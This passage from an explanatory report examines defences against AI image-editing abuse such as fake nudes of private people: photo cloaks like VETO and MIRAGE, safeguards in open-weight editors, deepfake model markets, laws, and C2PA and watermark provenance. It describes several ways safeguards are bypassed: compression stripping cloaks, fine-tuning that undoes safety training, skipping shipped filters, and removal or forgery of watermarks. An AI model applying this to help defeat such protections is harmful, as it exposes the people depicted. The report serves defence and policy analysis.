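Here aᵢ is the weight on region i of the photo. With four regions and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If all four weights are 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible value. The new eye then becomes an even mixture of eye, hair, wall and sleeve. VETO does the same for the weights that the source photo gives to the new picture. It uses an empty instruction while making the cloak, so Anna doesn't need to guess what someone will ask the editor to do.

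To test it, Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a set of 300 editing tasks on computer-generated source images. A third are harmless, a third would damage someone's reputation and a third involve graphic violence. Half the tasks in each group change something within the original scene, and the other half move the subject into a new one. Human raters judged whether each edit had succeeded:

| Cloak | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene | FIBO-Edit, new scene |
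|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| PhotoGuard | 11.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% | 41.3% |
| EditShield | 13.3% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 29.3% |
| DeContext | 38.0% | 50.7% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| VETO | 0.7% | 7.3% | 12.7% | 16.7% |

On FLUX.2, VETO let through one of 150 edits within a scene and 11 of 150 edits that created a new scene. PhotoGuard and EditShield did about as well on new scenes, but they needed perturbation budgets of 12 and 8. VETO used a budget of 4 and changed the photos much less visibly. On FIBO-Edit, VETO needed a budget of 12 and still let through one in six edits that created a new scene.

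The source images were synthetic, but VETO seems to work similarly on real photos. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, it cut FLUX.2's success rate from 75% to 2.5%, as scored by an automated judge.

Retrying helped attackers only a little. The automated judge rated 3.3% of first attempts on FLUX.2 as successful, and at least one of five attempts worked for 7.3% of the tasks. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 16%.

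Raters counted an edit as failed if it had obvious visual defects, even if the person was still recognisable. In a follow-up with 30 VETO-protected edits on FLUX.2, 95% of ratings noted a fault besides visual defects, such as a changed identity or a missing edit. But these ratings don't measure how often a friend would have recognised the person.

### A cloak made for one editor

VETO needs the editor's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the editor's internal numbers. Anna can therefore use it to make a cloak against FLUX.2, whose weights are public, but not against the editors in ChatGPT or Gemini.

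Cloaks made for one model also work on closely related models. Grebe and colleagues made cloaks with a compressed version of FLUX.2 and tested them on four others: the full-precision model, a faster version, one with an add-on for a painter's style, and a smaller model from the same family. The automated judge rated 1.3% to 6.0% of edits to cloaked photos as successful, compared with 67% to 77% without a cloak.

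A cloak has to be optimised for each unrelated editor it is meant to protect against. One cloak optimised for both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit held their success rates to 1.7% and 7.7%, but it needed a budget of 12 and changed the photo far more visibly than the cloak for FLUX.2 alone. Covering each additional editor would probably use more of the same limited budget.

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether older cloaks made with an open-weight editor would work on hosted editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. PhotoGuard and the other cloaks in the study spoiled edits by the model they were made for, but gave little protection against the hosted editors, which still returned high-quality pictures.

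MIRAGE alters a photo so that the services' own moderation software misclassifies it as forbidden content, such as a sexually explicit image, and refuses to edit it whatever the user asks. In June 2026, each of the three services refused more than 88% of edits to photos altered this way. However, the method used a budget of 16, and changes of that size can be visible. An attacker with more technical skill could reduce the refusal rate to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok, but an automated judge found that the person in the resulting pictures no longer looked the same.

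With this trick, Anna couldn't use those services to edit the cloaked copy herself, and a social network that scans uploads for nudity might flag her holiday photo. The trick also works only if the service checks the photo, so it doesn't stop someone who runs an editor on their own computer. VETO and MIRAGE therefore protect against different attackers. Neither study tested a photo with both cloaks.

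### What a social network does to the cloak

The results for VETO assume that the editor receives exactly the file Anna produced, but social networks usually change that file. According to *TrueFake* (2025), Facebook shrinks pictures to a maximum width of 720 pixels and X to 1,200, and both compress them. These steps discard fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of a cloak is such detail.

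Grebe and colleagues found that compressing photos almost completely removed the protection of their standard cloak. After compression alone, FLUX.2's success rate on cloaked photos was 99% of its rate on uncloaked photos treated the same way. After compression and resizing, which roughly imitates what social networks do, it was 102%, so the cloak had no measurable benefit.

Optimising a cloak on many cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies of the photo at once can make it sturdier. With such cloaks, the relative success rate after compression and resizing fell to 55% at a budget of 8 and 16% at a budget of 16, though the larger budget visibly degraded the photo. The cloaks held up less well against software made to remove them, with relative success rates of 94% and 53% at the same two budgets.

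The size of the original photo causes a separate problem. Grebe and colleagues worked mostly with images of 512 by 512 pixels, about a quarter of a megapixel. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that people typically share photos of 10 megapixels or more, which editors shrink before using. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so small variations between them cancel out. If a cloak resembles random noise and the editor shrinks the photo's width and height by a factor s, only 1/s² of the cloak's energy survives. For a 12-megapixel photo reduced to one megapixel, that is a twelfth.

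A cloak made for one megapixel and then enlarged works best within a narrow range of sizes, and Anna can't know which size an editor will use. Guo and colleagues' method, SRIM, covers the whole range of sizes and focuses each round of optimisation mainly on those where the cloak is weakest. They measured the visible difference between edits of the cloaked and original photos, on a scale where 0 means identical. At the least favourable size, SRIM scored 0.46 on a small version of FLUX.2, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. But compression cut SRIM's score from 0.40 to 0.15 in a test on 40 photos.

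*PREEMPT* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found that routine processing alone generally doesn't defeat existing protections, although cropping and resizing weakened them most. It scores a cloak by how much the cloak lowers the similarity in content between pictures. A cloak can lower that similarity without making the edit fail, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Grebe and colleagues'. Whether the edit succeeds matters more to Anna than the similarity score.

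Compression is also a problem for cloaks meant to protect against training. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) places its changes in the coarser patterns that compression tends to keep. A social network could avoid much of the problem by adding the cloak after its own compression, just before it publishes the photo. It could also supply the hardware, since VETO took 70 seconds and 34 GB of graphics memory for a small image, far beyond what an ordinary phone can handle.

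### Do cloaks stop undressing edits?

Undressing is among the best-documented abuses of image editors, but VetoBench doesn't include it. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four other cloaks against undressing: PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax. They generated images of 648 clothed adults, balanced by gender and representing 27 nationalities, so the test involved no real people. The editor was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that redraws only a chosen region of a photo.

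All four methods make the cloak for a particular region, so the person posting the photo has to guess which part an attacker will edit. The researchers scored the results like this:

score = 1 − (n + s)/2

Here n is 1 if a detector finds nudity and 0 if it doesn't, and s measures exposed skin from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the picture shows neither. The table gives the average scores for cloaks made to protect against edits of the body:

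| Cloak | Region guessed exactly | Worst mismatch tested |
|---|---|---|
| None (same edits) | 0.489 | 0.110 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.124 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.206 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.283 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.103 |

AdvPaint almost always prevented nudity when the guess was exact. As the mismatch grew, its score dropped to 0.739, then 0.457, then 0.283. These scores need to be compared with the first row, because the edits in the last column also produced more nudity in uncloaked photos. AdvPaint still helped in the worst case, but most pictures showed nudity. DiffVax was second best when the guess was exact, but it left obvious noise on the photos.

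When the guess was exact, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored lower than no cloak at all. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports a similar effect in other edits, where cloaks sometimes made the result follow the instruction more closely. A cloak can weaken the original photo's influence, making it easier for the editor to produce what the user asked for.

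The three cloaks other than DiffVax did disrupt the face. In the exact-guess test, they reduced the face's average similarity to the original from 0.60 to about 0.1. Qiwei and colleagues don't accept this as protection if the body is still sexualised, partly because the attacker still has the original photo with the real face.

#### Why earlier tests missed this

Earlier studies often judged cloaks by editing a photo with and without the cloak and comparing the two results pixel by pixel. One common measure, PSNR, depends only on the average squared difference between the pixels:

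PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / average squared difference)

A low PSNR means that the cloak changed the edit a lot. Researchers took that as a sign of success, but it doesn't show that the cloak protected the person in the photo. Two nude pictures of the same woman can differ in almost every pixel if the pose, lighting or background changes.

Across the BodyBench tests, PSNR and SSIM, which compares local structure, correlated only weakly with the protection score (−0.16 and −0.18), each accounting for about 3% of the variation. A third measure, of how well the whole picture matches a description, correlated more strongly (−0.55) but still accounted for only about 30%. The comparison also assumes that the edit of the uncloaked photo succeeded, which isn't always true.

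SRIM's scores may have the same weakness, because they too measure how much the edit changed. Grebe and colleagues avoided it by asking people whether the edit had worked.

Earlier tests also used different pictures and edits. One benchmark had just 42 base images, mostly of people shown only from the chest up, and the edits usually changed the background, so a cloak could do well without protecting anyone's body from being edited.

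BodyBench's scores may overstate how well the cloaks work, because its editor dates from 2022 and its detectors sometimes misclassified a cloak's noise as clothing. Qiwei and colleagues expect these cloaks to do worse on newer models they weren't made for.

The BodyBench and VETO studies tested different editors and different harms, and PhotoGuard is the only cloak they have in common, so BodyBench doesn't refute the VETO results. VETO also doesn't require guessing which part of the photo will be edited. Nobody has published a test of whether it stops undressing edits, so its 0.7% doesn't measure the risk of a fake nude.

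### Photos that Anna can't cloak

A cloak protects only the copy of a photo it is applied to. *BlurGuard* (2025) notes that a cloak can't help once an unprotected copy is public, because an attacker can use that copy instead. Someone who posted hundreds of pictures before hearing of cloaking can replace them on their own profile, but not in other people's downloads or on sites that copied them.

A person can cloak her own photos by altering them slightly to disrupt image models, but other people also take pictures of her. A colleague posts photos of the office party, the school publishes staff portraits, and a former partner has many photos that never went online. Even if she cloaks 199 of 200 available photos, an image-editing model that needs only one can use the last. Cloaks meant to disrupt training also work less well when the abuser has some unaltered photos.

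Anna also has to choose a cloak based on the editors that exist when she posts the photo, while an attacker can save the file and try it on every model released afterwards. The cloak might still work against a new version of FLUX.2, but it might fail against an editor with a different encoder. Anna could replace the photo on her profile with a newly cloaked copy each time a major editor appears, but that wouldn't protect copies people had already saved.

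## Which safeguards survive when the model runs on the user's own computer?

Someone who has saved a photo of Anna can open it in an image editor on their own computer, where no company sees the request. A cloak on the photo might still interfere. What remains of the other safeguards depends on where they operate:

| Where it operates | Examples | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
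| The provider's server | Checks on requests and pictures, face recognition gates, account suspensions | None of it comes with the files |
| Filter code shipped with the model | Nudity detectors | The user decides whether to run it |
| The model's weights | Safety training, concept erasure | It comes with the files, but further training can weaken it |
| The training data | Leaving out sexual images | The gap lasts until someone trains the model on such images |
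| Sites that distribute models | Sign-up forms, bans, removals | Existing copies keep working |

A person who has the model files can skip the first two safeguards without changing the model, because the filter code is a separate program. A filter helps a careful user avoid accidents but doesn't stop someone who chooses not to run it.

Safety training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights. Undoing it takes further training, which in several of Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests restored the ability to depict most of the erased celebrities. But once one person has done this and published the result, anyone can download a model without the safeguard.

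The developer usually won't know any of this has happened. Developers can no longer see what happens to a model once people download it, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute. A sign-up form can record who took a copy but can't control what they do with it.

### What Black Forest Labs did before releasing FLUX.2

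Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's precautions for its FLUX.2 models. The company filtered several categories of nude and pornographic images out of the training data, along with known child abuse imagery. It then trained the models further, in several rounds, to make them fail to produce sexual images of children or of real people without consent, whether the user typed a request or uploaded a photo.

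The company also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including requests to undress a clothed person in an uploaded photo, and human labellers judged the results. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Safety training had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

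Black Forest Labs published the released model's failure rates only relative to an early version's, so the remaining risk is hard to judge. If the early version had failed on 100 of 1,000 prompts, the released one would fail on 2 to 23. If it had failed on 500, the released one would fail on 10 to 115. A user at home can also keep trying, because there is no account to suspend.

The test covered the models as released. Black Forest Labs says it didn't measure how well the safeguards withstand further training, but it expects the safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an abuser would need.

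The non-commercial licence for the largest version requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand, and Black Forest Labs may check known deployers at random, according to the original model card reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a republished copy of the model. These terms could influence a small company with a public website, but not someone who runs the model at home and tells nobody. The smallest version, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts almost no conditions on use. Black Forest Labs expects people to run the klein models locally more than any others, though these also had the fewest failures in Cinder's test.

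Black Forest Labs requires users to share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading the large version of FLUX.2 from its official page, *FLUX.2-dev*. Unsloth republished the same weights without the sign-up step. The licence still applies to that copy, but Black Forest Labs has no record of who downloads it.

All the published measurements concern sexual imagery. FLUX.2's model card lists copying a character from a reference image, without further training, as a key feature. If someone used the model to make an image of Anna at a political rally she never attended, it would therefore be working as intended.

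### A Chinese editor with a shorter model card

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open-weight editor from Alibaba's Qwen team, has the same ability. According to the team's model card, it can make imaginative edits to a portrait while preserving the person's identity, and combine people from two separate photos into a convincing group shot. The card has no section on risks, filters or safety tests. The model is available under the Apache 2.0 licence and had 302,580 downloads in one month. In its launch post, Qwen recommends running the model locally for the best performance.

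Alibaba may have taken precautions that it didn't list in its short model card. Cinder's results suggest that Alibaba's models are less resistant to sexual misuse than FLUX.2, but one of Alibaba's competitors paid for the test.

### Why filtering the training data doesn't protect a face

Leaving sexual images out of the training data can limit one harm, the generation of sexual images, because the model has seen few naked bodies to learn from. But Black Forest Labs points out that a user may still be able to combine harmless features into a forbidden picture.

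An image-editing model can copy a face it never saw in training, because it learns the general skill of carrying the person in a reference image over into a new picture. Photos of other people teach this skill just as well, so deleting every photo of someone from the training data would not stop the model from copying that person's face. In Grebe and colleagues' tests, FLUX.2 copied the faces of people who had never existed.

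To prevent this, a developer would have to either train the model on almost no pictures of people, which would make it draw them badly, or not teach it to use reference images, which would leave it unable to edit photos.

Other people can also supply the images that the developer left out of the training data. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported filtering inappropriate content from its training data. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined fake sexual images and videos on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan, and detection software attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan. Such attributions are imperfect, but errors are unlikely to account for a share that large. Users can train Wan further on sexual material, then use its existing ability to animate a person from one photo to make sexual videos of that person.

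### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted publicly downloadable models of particular people. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and generated no pictures. On Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of 433 each. Four-fifths were LoRAs, and many descriptions mentioned using as few as 20 photos.

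A second part of the study covered 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and another host, Hugging Face. It classified about 2,080 as models of real people, 96% of which depicted women. Civitai hosted around nine in ten of these models. Among the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy", while fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

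Download counts don't measure how many pictures people made, since one download could lead to thousands or none. The method also over-represents famous subjects. Someone who trains a model on a colleague has little reason to tag her as a celebrity, or to upload the model at all, and the second sample left out models with few downloads. Even so, one of the people tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

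Civitai users could also pay others to make such models. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 paid requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 323 asked for depictions of real people, most often female celebrities. 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that at least one request on the site concerned a private person with no significant online presence.

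The hosts' rules left gaps. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai's ban on suggestive depictions applied mainly to the example pictures on its pages, so an uploader could post harmless examples and offer a model capable of much worse. Civitai enforced its rules about children more strictly, and the researchers found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors.

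### What changed when hosts banned them

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), covers private individuals as well as celebrities, and even harmless pictures. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Another host, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted models of celebrities that July, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

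Users saved many of the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to download and reupload them. If all 5,000 came from the collection that Hawkins and colleagues counted, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest may have disappeared from public sites or moved elsewhere.

In early 2026 Cui and colleagues followed links from the 4chan board and found 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual. One archive supplied 98.7% of them. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

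A host could avoid this problem by catching a harmful model before anyone downloads it, but screening is difficult. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) points out that users can combine and share add-ons before anyone has inspected a picture made with them. Generating test pictures may also create illegal images. Descriptions often give a host little information. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on one large host and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter. Both studies therefore look for ways to recognise a harmful add-on without generating pictures.

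Mai and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind detect a category of content rather than a particular person. If Anna suspected that someone had trained a model on her photos, the host could generate pictures with it and compare them with her face, but that might create new intimate images of her. The researchers suggest that matching her photo directly against the model's weights might work one day.

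### Abusers no longer need a model of the person

Bans on likeness models may protect celebrities more than private individuals. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual LoRAs that were each made to depict one person, and 98.6% depicted famous women. But of the 24,105 fake sexual images and videos they identified on the board over 41 days, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. For videos alone, the figure was 60.3%.

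Requests for pictures of people who weren't celebrities outnumbered requests for pictures of celebrities by nearly three to one. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to tools that need only one photo, since celebrities had been the easiest targets when tools needed a whole collection.

Cui and colleagues describe this as a shift, because earlier studies had found that only 4.7% of targets weren't celebrities. Part of the difference probably comes from where researchers looked, since the best-known site in those studies allowed only celebrities. The software that sorted the pictures was right only 88% of the time in a check of 100 images. Even so, a large share of the people on this board were not famous.

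### Undressing apps

Undressing apps and websites offer this ability to people who don't want to install a model. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school used one such site to make fake nudes of classmates from ordinary social media photos. One of the girls depicted sued the company behind the site in October 2025. The company is hard to hold to account because it is incorporated in the British Virgin Islands and has employees in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

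*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, identified 181 websites offering this service or a similar one. Together they received over 40 million unique visitors a month, with 9 million going to the largest site. Some charged as little as $1 per picture. Only two checked that users were adults.

ISD's earlier study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The two studies' figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the later study covered more sites and counted visitors instead of visits.

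These sites depend on mainstream companies for customers and money. ISD found that more than 5.7 million visits to them came from social media, including 1.8 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X. It also found over 600 identical advertisements for undressing tools that had run on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, despite Meta's commitment to act against them. Many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries.

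Apple and Google have made undressing apps harder to find. When the institute searched their app stores for common terms in March 2026, the apps appeared readily. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. Access to the websites is harder to cut off, because more than half of visits to the ten largest came from people who went straight to the address, and only a quarter came from search engines. Removing the sites from search results might still reduce new users over time, since some direct visitors probably first found the site through a search.

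General-purpose apps can also make fake nudes without advertising it. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swapping services, 70% of which put a face on a nude image when asked. A ban on apps marketed as undressing tools would not cover these services.

### Laws aimed at the tools

The EU already bans undressing tools, and child protection groups want a universal ban. The Internet Watch Foundation's *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026), a statement backed by more than 100 organisations and individuals, calls for one and argues that the tools have no positive use.

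In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences covering image generators intended to produce child abuse imagery or intimate pictures of people without their consent. Because the law depends on what the maker intended rather than what the program can do, a general-purpose editor would normally fall outside it, even if some customers use it to undress people in photos.

Texas uses a similar test. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing such images. Minnesota's HF 1606 instead prohibits whoever controls a website or program from letting users digitally undress an identifiable person, whatever the program's main purpose. It exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so it clearly covers an app with one button but might not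 cover a model that the user has to install and adapt.

The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including fakes, but not to create them. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in England and Wales or the United States under the laws against image generators. Intent could be hard to prove if police find a model on a computer but no prompts or pictures. An abuser might also combine a general editing model with a LoRA of one person. Neither component is designed to produce sexual images, so it is unclear which, if either, the law would treat as an illegal generator.

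These laws don't help if someone uses a downloaded editor to show Anna drunk at work, because they cover only sexual images.

### Does friction still protect anyone?

Critics of open release argue that it makes safeguards permanently optional. Black Forest Labs partly agrees, acknowledging that it can't withdraw every copy if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. The Stable Diffusion family, which dates from 2022, still accounted for 42.4% of the images that Cui and colleagues could trace, excluding partly altered photos.

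Abusers can keep using the models they already have, which weakens the case for holding back a new one. A new release adds more harm the better or easier to use it is than the old ones, so a model that needs a single photo instead of twenty could add a lot. Black Forest Labs also argues that open models support competition, research and security. Research on protecting people relies on them too, since Grebe and colleagues needed FLUX.2's weights to make cloaks against it.

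Supporters of restrictions on hosts, app stores and payments argue that many abusers act on impulse and give up if the tool is hard to find or pay for. The Grok episode supports this, because use rose and fell with how easy the feature was to reach.

In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the forum Mr. Deepfakes closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sharing sites for 48 weeks around these events. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how many fakes people would have posted without these events. Posts of fakes and requests for them rose above that estimate on all three sites, although on one the increase began before the forum closed.

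The three sites didn't appear to be removing fakes, so users who lost one forum had easy alternatives. The increases don't show that total activity grew or stayed the same, because the study didn't subtract the activity that ended with Mr. Deepfakes. Restrictions that affect many services at once, such as those from payment companies, might work better than closing one site, but nobody has measured their effect on the total.

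Friction also deters fewer people when skilled users make pictures for others. On the 4chan board, most people who asked for pictures couldn't make them, and a small group of producers did it for them. The most prolific producer posted 780 items in less than six weeks. A man who can't find an undressing app, or can't get his payment through, may give up, but he can also post Anna's photo there and wait for a stranger to make the picture.

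## Do watermarks and image matching help once the picture exists?

Once a stranger has made and posted the picture of Anna, it is too late to prevent the depiction with refusals or face checks. Other tools may still help her show that the picture is synthetic, find out which service produced it, or slow its spread.

### A signed record attached to the file

Provenance metadata is a signed record of an image's origin and edits, attached to the image file. Many companies follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

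When a service such as ChatGPT makes a picture, its software creates a record stating who issued it, that an AI model made the picture, and when. The software also computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the image data changes. The company then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. According to the C2PA, this check can reveal whether someone altered the record or the image after signing, but not whether the picture shows something that really happened.

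The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the pixels. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some social networks delete it. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. None still had a record, because X strips metadata from uploads, so an abuser who posts there doesn't have to remove it.

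A platform could treat any picture without a record as suspicious, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would work only if genuine photos had records too. Most of the photos on Anna's phone probably don't have them.

A record can also mislead people. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that they could replace a signed image's timestamp without the checking tools detecting the change. In one case they describe, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. For Anna, a fake with a camera's signature would be worse than a fake with no record, because it would look like evidence that the scene was real.

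Records can also expire. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. If Anna saved a signed picture as evidence, the signature might fail the check by the time a court looked at it.

### A signal hidden in the pixels

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so a screenshot copies it too. Google DeepMind's SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder that makes tiny changes to a finished picture and a decoder that looks for them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe training the two together to make this sum as small as possible:

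ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and τ is a random everyday change such as compression or cropping. The function ℓ measures the decoder's error. The first term grows when the decoder misses a watermark after the change, and the second grows when it finds one in an unmarked picture. The condition keeps the visible difference d below a limit ε. As with image cloaking, a higher limit makes the signal more robust but easier to see.

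The decoder produces a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to count as a detection. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, use a threshold for one watermark with a hidden 256-bit message. The detector reads 256 bits from a picture and counts how many match the expected message. In an unmarked picture, the bits behave like coin tosses, so on average 128 match, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The detector reports a watermark if at least 147 match, which happens by chance in about 1% of unmarked pictures.

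If compression flips 20% of the bits in a marked picture, about 205 still agree and the detector will almost certainly find the watermark. If heavier damage flips 45% of them, about 141 agree on average, and the detector finds the watermark only about a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to 160 would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.004%, but the detector would miss about 99% of the heavily damaged pictures.

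When marked items are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives an example about text that applies equally to images. Suppose a platform scans a million items, of which 1,000 have a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of watermarks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 900 items correctly and 999 wrongly. If 100,000 items were marked, it would flag 90,000 correctly and 900 wrongly, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags as watermarked pictures become more common.

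#### OpenAI adopts Google's watermark

OpenAI began adding signed C2PA records to its images in 2024. In April 2026 it said that Images 2.0 also had an invisible watermark, which it could check with internal tools. On 19 May, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that OpenAI was adding the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI also opened a web page where anyone can check a picture for a C2PA record or a SynthID watermark. The record holds more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. According to *Dream machine* (2026), SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items by that month.

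Ali ran an early independent test by submitting the 200 pictures from X to OpenAI's checker, along with 200 real photos from before 2015. The checker found SynthID in 36 of the AI pictures and none of the real photos. All 36 appeared on X on or after 25 April, which suggests that OpenAI had started using the watermark almost a month before announcing it.

The checker found a watermark in 36 of the 55 pictures (65%) from that date on. The watermark didn't necessarily fail in the other 19, since users may have made some of them earlier or before the rollout reached them. The checker raised no false alarms on 200 real photos, which is encouraging, but with so few photos the true rate could be as high as 1.8%.

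### How well do watermarks survive?

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photos, using 30 kinds of everyday changes. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method. With every change at the test's maximum severity, SynthID still found 99.7%. These are the developer's own results, and they cover accidental damage rather than deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive.

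Someone may also run a picture through another AI editor without meaning to remove its watermark. Lee and Cho tested eight watermarking methods against ordinary edits with five editors, at a target false alarm rate of 1%. Seven were still detected in at least 98.6% of pictures with every editor. The eighth, an older method called Tree-Ring, was detected in 63% to 80%. After five edits in a row with one editor, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other methods were still at 100%. The eight methods didn't include SynthID.

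Deliberate attacks are a harder test. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of distortion and attack. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but none survived everything. Watermarks embedded during generation held up better against the most destructive attacks than those added to a finished picture. SynthID is added afterwards, but it may not share that group's average weakness.

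Even the sturdier group has failed against attacks designed for it. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports results for four such watermarks, including Gaussian Shading, one of the best performers in the tests by Abud and colleagues. Random guessing would rank a watermarked picture above an unmarked one half the time, but after the removal attack, the detectors did so less than 10% of the time. After a forgery attack, they ranked pictures with a faked watermark above unmarked ones almost every time.

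Someone could forge a watermark to make a real photo look synthetic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, calls this a reversal attack. For example, a man who secretly photographed a woman could add a forged watermark and claim that the picture was AI-generated. The team recommends storing an identification number in the watermark that links to a signed record kept online. If a social network stripped the record from the file, a checker could still use the number to retrieve it and compare it with the picture.

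### What a missing watermark shows

If OpenAI's checker finds nothing, the picture may still be synthetic. OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists several possible reasons: the file lost its metadata, something damaged the watermark, the picture came from an older OpenAI model, or another company's model made it. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also leave the watermark out.

A missing watermark will remain weak evidence that a picture is real for as long as many fakes come from tools that don't add one. As an example with invented percentages, suppose Anna's employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture of her is fake. If 30% of such fakes come from services that add a watermark the employer can check, and 95% of those watermarks survive, a fake would have a detectable watermark 28.5% of the time. If the employer checks and finds none, the chance that the picture is fake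 drops only to 42%. If the employer does find one, and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the chance rises above 99%.

A detected watermark doesn't prove that the scene is invented, because ChatGPT would presumably also mark a genuine photo that somebody had only asked it to brighten. OpenAI warns people not to infer a particular account or person from the result, so Anna can learn which company to complain to, but not who made the picture.

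### Who sees the label?

Most people who come across a picture of Anna won't upload it to a checker, so they would learn that it is synthetic only if the social network read the hidden signals and displayed a label. To test how often this happens, Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

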